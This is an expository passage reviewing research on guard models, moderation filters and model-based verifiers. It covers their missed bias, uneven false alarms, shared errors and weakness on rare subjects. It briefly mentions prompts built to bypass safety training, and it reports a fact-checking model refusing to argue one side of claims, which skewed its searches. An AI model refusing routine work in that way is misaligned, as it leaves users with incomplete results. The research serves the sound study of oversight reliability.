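Filters can still remove most obviously harmful content. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an external filter reduced the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, mainly by blocking requests before they reached the model. It also blocked 24 safe requests. The test covered harm in general rather than bias.

Hateful text is harder to filter. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors on text from six older language models. OpenAI's omni-moderation, a free service that checks text for harmful content, caught 85.4% of the hateful texts. Its false alarm rate, estimated from the size of the dataset, was about 16%. A company should expect somewhat worse results, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to give the best score on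 the test data.

The service's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4. F1 tends to fall when a smaller share of the texts is hateful, and that share was 72% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for GPT-4. A detector with the same error rates on both sets would score about 0.89 and 0.77, so the difference in shares could explain a little under half of the gap. More capable models may also produce hate that is harder to detect.

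Language models have changed more than the filters applied to them. Becker and colleagues collected 1,836 responses from each of three newer models. Half of the requests asked for something negative about a group and half for something positive or neutral, and many included text designed to bypass safety training. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b usually refused and wrote no hateful texts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 1,253. In this test, a filter on either OpenAI model would have had no overt hate to remove, only the subtler material that filters handle worst.

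*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On HateXplain, a set of mostly explicit posts, OpenAI's service missed 9% of the hateful posts but flagged 41% of the harmless ones. On a set of posts with implied stereotypes, it missed 53%. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that avoid slurs.

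AutoMod, the filter the streaming site Twitch offers its users, did even worse. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports that it caught only 6% of the hateful texts in one set without explicit language and 7% in another. Of all the hateful messages it missed, 89.8% contained no profanity.

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the kind of verifier this subject requires. The researchers combined 12 datasets of hate speech, stereotypes and gendered job descriptions, and tested several ways to detect bias in them. One was Llama Guard 3, a *guard model*, which is a language model trained to screen the inputs and outputs of other models. Another was an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 70B, given instructions and ten relevant examples. The third was DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers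 trained for the task.

The last column applies the earlier formula to an invented generator whose outputs are biased 10% of the time.

| Verifier | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts rejected | Biased share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% | 18.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with examples | 4.6% | 55.7% | 1.1% |
| DeBERTa | 4.7% | 22.5% | 0.7% |

Llama Guard 3 would cut the biased share by less than half, and about three quarters of the outputs it rejected would be unbiased. The second verifier would reject more than half of all unbiased text. DeBERTa looks much better, but it was trained on other examples from the same 12 datasets. Some of these datasets consist of sentences that differ by only a few words, and DeBERTa made no mistakes on one of them, so it would probably do worse on new text.

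Llama Guard's scores vary widely around its average. With ten examples in its prompt, its F1 score (here out of 100) was 90 on HateXplain, 36 on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, and 0 on a set of sentences about gender and occupations. The zero isn't necessarily a defect, because many sentences that link a gender with a job, like Gopher's example of the woman who is a nurse, are harmless on their own, and a guard model that rejected them all would be useless. But this filter would do almost nothing about a generator that keeps portraying women as nurses.

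### Filtering ordinary conversations

The tests above use collections of texts, many of them chosen to be difficult. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) applied a guard model to conversations closer to normal use. They started from a stereotype, such as that women are emotional, and had gpt-4o-mini play a user who asks about related topics, basing each question on the previous answer. They instructed it not to state negative stereotypes or try to trick the model being tested. gpt-4o-mini also judged whether the answers supported the stereotype.

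In three of the six models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, 18% to 20% of five-turn conversations contained at least one biased answer. Asking about the stereotype directly in a single question produced biased answers 3% to 13% of the time. Across all six models, continuing to ten turns produced a first biased answer in another 8% to 11% of conversations.

They then applied ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, to the finished conversations. If it scored a question or an answer at 0.5 or higher, they counted that turn and everything after it as blocked. In an older test with fixed and often hostile questions, the filter had stopped most conversations by the fifth turn. It stopped fewer of the new conversations, and some of the answers it let through were biased.

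Part of the reason is that the judge counted an answer as biased if it made a stereotype seem normal or justified, while guard models mainly look for more obvious harm. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately with those of three human annotators. But most of what people see from a chatbot is polite answers to polite questions, so a filter that depends on hostile wording will miss much of the bias they encounter.

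### False alarms still fall unevenly

Lowering the threshold would catch more bias but also remove more harmless text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds no setting that works well for tweets, because a filter either removes a lot of harmless text or misses a large share of the hate. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive without attacking any protected group.

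The 2021 finding about identity terms still holds, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the threshold. In Becker and colleagues' data, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that said gay people are awesome. The problem didn't appear in the original study, and the researchers attribute the difference to the thresholds they had chosen. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that newer language models also make uneven errors when only the group in a sentence changes.

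*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested three guard models and four training-data filters on sentences from the web. All three guard models flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 38.1% and 21.5% for Llama Guard 3, 48.1% and 33.0% for MD-Judge, and 68.3% and 43.6% for Qwen3Guard. One of the training-data filters, a list of sexual words, showed a similar gap.

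If Qwen3Guard treated a generator's outputs the same way, it would accept 31.7% of those with a transgender mention and 56.4% of those with a cisgender one. This harm filter would then create a distributional bias of its own, reducing the odds of a transgender mention relative to a cisgender one by 44%, whatever those odds were before filtering.

The real effect on ordinary text is probably smaller. Every sentence in this comparison had already been flagged by at least one training-data filter, which is why all the rates are so high. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of the rest of the sentence, and web pages about transgender people may contain more sexual material. The finding that human annotators would keep 91.3% of what the guard models flagged calls for similar caution, because there were only two annotators and the researchers had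 picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

The dialect problem also persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews earlier research that found that training-data filters disproportionately remove African American English. In other languages, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) found that five moderation systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

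In 2021, filters' dialect errors all went in the same direction, but they no longer do. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on five dialects of English, including Jamaican and Indian English. One filter blocked too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many toxic ones. A developer who replaced the first filter with the second might stop silencing these speakers but expose them to more abuse.

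## Errors that the verifier shares with the generator

A developer who doesn't trust one filter can add a second and accept an output only if it passes both. The second filter helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Language models probably share many mistakes, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. If nurses in that text are usually women, the generator learns to write them that way, and a verifier trained on the same text is unlikely to flag the result.

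### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose that one verifier wrongly accepts 10% of biased stories and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept a biased story 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, so adding the weaker verifier to the better one cuts false acceptances tenfold. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

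P(both accept) = f₁f₂ + ρ √[f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes.

| Correlation | Biased stories that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

The better verifier would let through 50 on its own. In the last row, every story that gets past it also gets past the other one, so the second check only adds work and false alarms.

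A verifier can also share errors with the generator it checks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images. Some of the answers were their own and some came from the other five models, but the verifiers were not told which model had written each one. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how deceptive each generator's errors were, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

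Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers. With odds ratios of that size, it would accept 37% to 68% of its own wrong answers. If half of the generator's answers are good and the verifier accepts 95% of those, 83% of accepted answers would be good when the generator is a different model, but only 58% to 72% when the verifier checks its own answers. A developer who measured the verifier on another model's mistakes would expect 83% in both cases.

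Better generators also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and found that weak generators often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect. Strong ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason from it consistently. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult mathematics. All three verifiers in this comparison caught errors most easily in the weakest model's answers, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the most trouble catching errors in its own answers.

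### One sentence, seven groups

A verifier can have a blind spot for one group and still do very well on a standard test. In November 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reported a test of this with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detectors. The researchers filled each template with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 are hateful whichever group they mention and 96 are harmless. The measure was

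excess error(g) = error rate for group g − average error rate for the other six groups

This is the paired test described earlier, with seven versions of each sentence instead of two.

All four models came from Chinese companies. On HateCheck as a whole, each scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences it caught and the share of harmless ones it cleared. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

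By this calculation, Hy4 let through roughly 9% of the hateful sentences about women and 1% of those about the other groups. If a generator wrote equal numbers of these sentences about all seven groups, women would be the target of 14% of them before filtering and about 60% of those that Hy4 let through.

The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates it missed. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but they suggest that the errors don't come from failing to detect the hostility.

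Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic didn't clearly help. With HateCheck's definition in the prompt, the excess fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The gaps in false alarms largely vanished under the same control. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that people use about their own group, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. (The 2021 DeepMind findings on identity terms had no control of this kind.)

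All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, 9.5 times the 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the models labeled as hateful a sentence that abuses an individual or another target that isn't a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these sentences not hateful because they don't attack a protected group, though many people would agree with the models.

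But the fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, did not share the blind spot about women. It missed only two of the hateful templates about women, so adding it to Hy4 would have closed nearly the whole gap. Adding it would also have produced more false alarms, because MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. MiniMax also had the lowest overall accuracy of the four, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked it last.

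### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

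Models from the same company agreed more with one another, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Their measure has the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

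The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Without correcting for it, accurate models would look alike only because they are usually right.

Kim and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

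Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong for the same answer. Question writers also often include one especially tempting wrong option, which can lead both models to the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, but this finding doesn't rule out bad answer keys.

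Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, a task closer to the subject of bias. They simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms' decisions were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation around 20% got none. Some of those rejections are presumably correct, because every firm should turn down an applicant who doesn't fit the job. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

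### Juries of models

A jury of k judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors is worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Hiring more judges of the same sort wouldn't help much, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict less than one.

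*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error shared by all the judges in an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores or disagreements, so a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Whether extra votes help depends on the task. Iyengar examined eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one vote with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the success rate by up to 4.8 points. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges already give, so it works well when most of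 them reject most wrong answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison used 5,003 judgments of essays, dialogues and other texts that had human ratings.

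On the 84 graded judgments where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, did a little better, repeating the wrong answer in 86.5% of its verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Letting Jev decide the cases it was sure of and sending the rest to a language model of this tier beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Juries brought no significant gain. (Such a combination can still be worth using because it is cheap. On seven of the nine sets of texts, it matched the best language model for less than half the cost.)

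The 96% needs a caveat, because some of the errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the average rater's. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from texts with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of those.

### More drafts and the same tests

Drawing more drafts doesn't make a verifier less likely to accept a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this with short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs until one passed the task's standard tests, then ran a much longer set of tests to check whether it worked.

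In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so they would miss this bug no matter how many drafts the model generated.

In practice, more attempts made the results worse, because the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts and later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the calculation ignored computing time. At that penalty, making no attempts is better if fewer than 80% of accepted programs are correct.

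The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, also changes with the generator. Iyengar found that it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found that it was higher for weaker models.

A strong model's accepted programs can be more reliable than a weak model's even when a larger share of its mistakes pass the tests, because it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90% (invented figures), and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

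A developer who upgrades the generator should measure the verifier again. Moving the threshold may be enough for verifiers that give scores, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to move. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed a stronger generator's wrong answers more often than a weaker one's at a fixed threshold. Only 9 did after he adjusted the threshold so that each generator's correct answers passed at the same rate.

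### Leanings in a fact-checker's searches

A model's own leanings can affect fact-checking even when the system looks up evidence, because in many systems a model also decides what to search for. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system called HerO. A language model writes an imaginary article about the claim, the software searches for real text that resembles the article, and a model then reaches a verdict from the retrieved text. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for every step.

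In separate runs on the same 500 claims, the model was told to write articles that supported each claim, refuted it or treated it evenly. The instruction changed the retrieved evidence considerably. Of the documents retrieved using either the supporting or the refuting articles, only 42% were retrieved using both.

The verdicts changed much less. With supporting articles, the system called 32.4% of claims supported, up from 28.4%. With refuting or even-handed articles, no category's share changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

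The refuting articles barely moved the totals, which is mildly reassuring, but totals can hide changes that cancel out. The system's overall score fell from 0.518 to 0.49, so results for individual claims had changed. The system also searched a prepared store of relevant text, and a slanted search could do more damage on the open web.

The model also had its own slant. It refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write refuting articles for only two. Refusing to argue for a falsehood is reasonable in a chatbot, but in a search tool it means the system searches less thoroughly for supporting evidence, including for controversial claims that turn out to be true.

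### Ways to reduce shared error

Taking the verifier from a different company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activations with a simple classifier called a *probe*. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

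The formula for two verifiers shows why the gain is so small. If each accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Improving accuracy usually helps more. If both verifiers accept only 15% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, joint acceptance falls to 6.8%.

Still, using the generator to check itself seems like a mistake, because the models in *Verification Mirage* accepted their own errors much more readily. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of their models had written, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text.

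Training a verifier for its task can make it more accurate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much better at checking solutions, including other models' solutions, after they were explicitly trained to verify. The story-bias specialist described earlier also made different mistakes from the general judge, so the two might work well together. But a specialist can inherit errors from whatever labeled its training data. A language model checked the story-bias specialist's training labels, and the Decider's training code used an OpenAI model to label some examples.

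People are the main source of labels that don't depend on a model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that we need trusted labels to find out where a judge errs and in which direction. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), human experts scored 302 answers, which showed that four of the five models scoring the same answers were too lenient. Comparing the models only with one another could have made the strict model look like the outlier.

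Reviewers can't read everything, so it helps to send them the claims most likely to be false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Of the 10% of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector worked much less well on kinds of claims that weren't in its training data.

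*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors in a chain of reasoning for both people and models to notice, probably because there is nothing on the page to point to. A distributional bias is hard to spot in a single story for the same reason.

Some checks work without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both must share an error. After correcting for a general tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. The check can't reveal an error that both models make consistently, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

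Swapping the group in a sentence works the same way. Hy4's verdict changed with the group in 10.5% of the hateful templates, and each change involved a mistake in one direction or the other. A verifier that missed hatred of every group equally would pass this test.

The simplest independent check for a skew across many outputs is to count. A program that tallies "he" and "she" in 1,000 stories about surgeons will make some mistakes, but they won't come from assumptions about surgeons' gender.

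## Sparse data: rare facts, small groups and less-used languages

Counting pronouns works for surgeons because a developer can easily get 1,000 stories about them. Such counts are harder for a small ethnic group, an obscure village or a dialect that people seldom write down. The generator has also learned little about these subjects, so it tends to fall back on what is common elsewhere. The verifier has few examples or documents to judge by, so it tends to catch fewer of the resulting errors.

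Falling back can be sensible. Statisticians who have only a few observations often blend them with a more general pattern:

estimate = (n × local share + m × general share) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of local observations, and m is the weight given to the general pattern, measured in observations. In an invented example, women make up 80% of the nurses in a model's training text but only 50% of those in text about one small country, and m is 100.

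| Sentences about nurses in that country | Estimated share of women |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

Blending usually lowers the average error across all countries, but it increases the error for small countries that differ from the rest. Language models don't explicitly apply this formula, but some of their mistakes look as if they did something similar.

### Falling back on common answers

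In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied how models fall back on common answers. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tasks with exactly one right answer, so that any pull towards common answers would show up as a mistake.

One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", the model correctly decoded the letters as i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel". Another task was to count a row of identical letters. The model did well when the answer was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% on most other lengths. The third task was to form an acronym from a list of words, and the model did better when the result was a common word.

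| | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After retraining one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had already computed what it needed, but its bias toward common answers then led it to a different one. The second row is good evidence for this in counting and acronyms, because the extra instruction contains no information about the answers. The third row is harder to interpret. The model couldn't have memorized the test answers, since none appeared in the retraining data, but retraining may also have taught it the task. Retraining helped a little even with multiplication, where no answer is common enough to bias the model much.

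In all three tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs. That isn't true of a question about a small group that the training text barely mentions. If the model never learned how the group's members live, telling it to ignore general patterns won't supply that knowledge.

### Judges that prefer familiar statements

A fact-checking model often has to decide whether a source supports a claim, a relation researchers call *entailment*. Its answer should depend only on whether the claim follows from the source. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers also depend on whether the claim is familiar to them, which the paper calls *attestation bias*.

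They replaced the source sentence with a random one about the same people or places, so that the claim no longer followed. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that he is a politician from Texas, although that fact is probably in a model's training data. The three models tested, including GPT-3.5, were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept a claim if they labeled it true when asked about it separately.

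The verifier's bias toward familiar claims compounds the generator's. If a generator makes unsupported familiar claims four times as often as unsupported unfamiliar ones, and the verifier is twice as likely to accept the familiar ones, the unsupported claims that the verifier accepts will include eight times as many familiar ones as unfamiliar ones.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that attestation bias does harm only when the source sentence is unfamiliar, as it usually is when the subject is obscure. Its workaround substantially reduced the harm in two models.

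Models also use word frequency as a shortcut, tending to accept a claim if its verb is more common than the verb in the source. This often works, because general words are usually more common than specific ones, and "she whispered to him" implies "she talked to him". In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) separated cases where the shortcut gives the right answer from cases where it gives the wrong one. They scored models out of 100 on distinguishing valid inferences from invalid ones, before and after training the models on examples of inference.

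| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Training improved the smaller model by 11 points where the shortcut works and by less than one point where the shortcut fails. A developer who looked only at the average would think the judge had become better at inference in general. The only large model in the study hardly changed in either case.

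### Rare facts

Early research found that language models answered questions about rare facts poorly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without them. Removing them considerably lowered accuracy on questions that had originally had many such documents.

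People with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) also found little benefit from size. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in its test, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters and a version of GPT-3 all scored between 15% and 19%.

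That forecast has held up poorly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether a model stores a fact and whether it can produce it on request. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked questions without that text, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that venue?).

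GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the rare ones go missing.

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The gap in storage is only five points, but the gap in recall is 21 points without reasoning and 12.5 with it. Letting a model reason before it answers is an easy way to reduce its disadvantage on rare facts, though it takes more computing time.

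Most models did worse on the reverse question than on the direct one when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. A verifier that is given a proposed answer may therefore recognize a fact that the generator failed to recall.

Even the least-viewed fifth of the study's subjects have Wikipedia pages, so its figures don't apply to a village or custom without one. Such a subject may be missing from the model altogether.

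### Missing documents and bad ones

*Retrieval*, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt, helped with rare facts from the start. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool answered questions about the least popular subjects more accurately than the much larger GPT-3. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because the search returned misleading text for questions they could already answer correctly.

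But retrieval depends on what people have written, and they write less about rare subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a retrieval system on questions about things shown in pictures. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. A second system scored 71.1% and 40.3%. Of the 1,200 failures the researchers examined, 26.0% occurred because the subject was missing from the documents, and another 12.1% because the search didn't find a document that existed.

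Finding similar gaps in the two systems does not confirm that the documents are the cause, although the paper treats it as confirmation. The systems could share other weaknesses, and missing subjects account for only about a quarter of the failures.

Search tools also have blind spots. Many convert each text to a list of numbers and look for documents whose numbers resemble the query's. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, placed one relevant entry among 799 unrelated ones and checked whether it ranked in the top 50. With Contriever, a widely used search model, it did so about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. The test is harsh, since the query can be as broad as "Romanesque architecture" and the entry a single church. Still, the same entries kept ranking too low, and the researchers could partly predict which ones from the entries' numbers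 alone. Adding background from Wikipedia to documents that mention such entries improved search results by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

*RPDR* (2026) found that search models often match the common part of a rare name, such as "John", and return a document about someone else. Training the models on examples chosen for their rare names helped.

The few web pages about an obscure topic may also be unreliable. Researchers call a topic without good sources a *data void*. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about false claims from Kremlin-linked websites and collected 416 responses. Only 5% of the responses repeated the false claim, and 8% (34 responses) cited a site in the Kremlin-linked Pravda network. All 34 were responses to the ten narrowly worded prompts rather than the three about widely debunked claims.

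Alyukov and colleagues argue that gaps in reliable coverage explain this better than a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots. The two explanations are compatible, however, because a propagandist would do best to publish on topics that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes attempts of this kind. In that investigation, almost a fifth of chatbots' responses to questions about the war in Ukraine, asked in five languages, cited Russian state-attributed sources. Such sources are a much broader category than the Pravda network, which may explain the higher figure.

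A careful system would at least point out when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained such a contradiction, and only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT and Claude models kept their own answer most often. With Gemini and two open models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the explanation given to the user. Flagging was rarest on the set of false claims that misled models most.

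On a rare subject, a model can be wrong whether it keeps its own answer or follows the document. Its own answer may repeat the common pattern, and the document may contain errors and be the only page on the topic.

A model could also decline to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the large models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the documents didn't contain the right one. But requiring them to decline in such cases would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. The researchers instead combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgment of whether the documents were sufficient, which increased the share of correct answers among those the model gave by 2% to 10%.

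Declining to answer doesn't make the service equal, though. If the picture system above declined exactly the questions it gets wrong, all its answers would be right, but it would answer 74% of the questions about the most popular subjects and only 41% of those about the least popular. That is better than giving wrong answers, but the system would still be much less useful to people who ask about obscure subjects.

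### Dialects and less-used languages

Like the Gopher models, verifiers can have trouble with dialects. *Not Safe for All*, the August 2026 audit mentioned earlier, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image prompts in five dialects of English and compared the filters' verdicts on each version. The table gives the results for NSFW-T, an open filter, on harmless prompts and for OpenAI's moderation service on harmful ones.

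| | Harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts OpenAI's service caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

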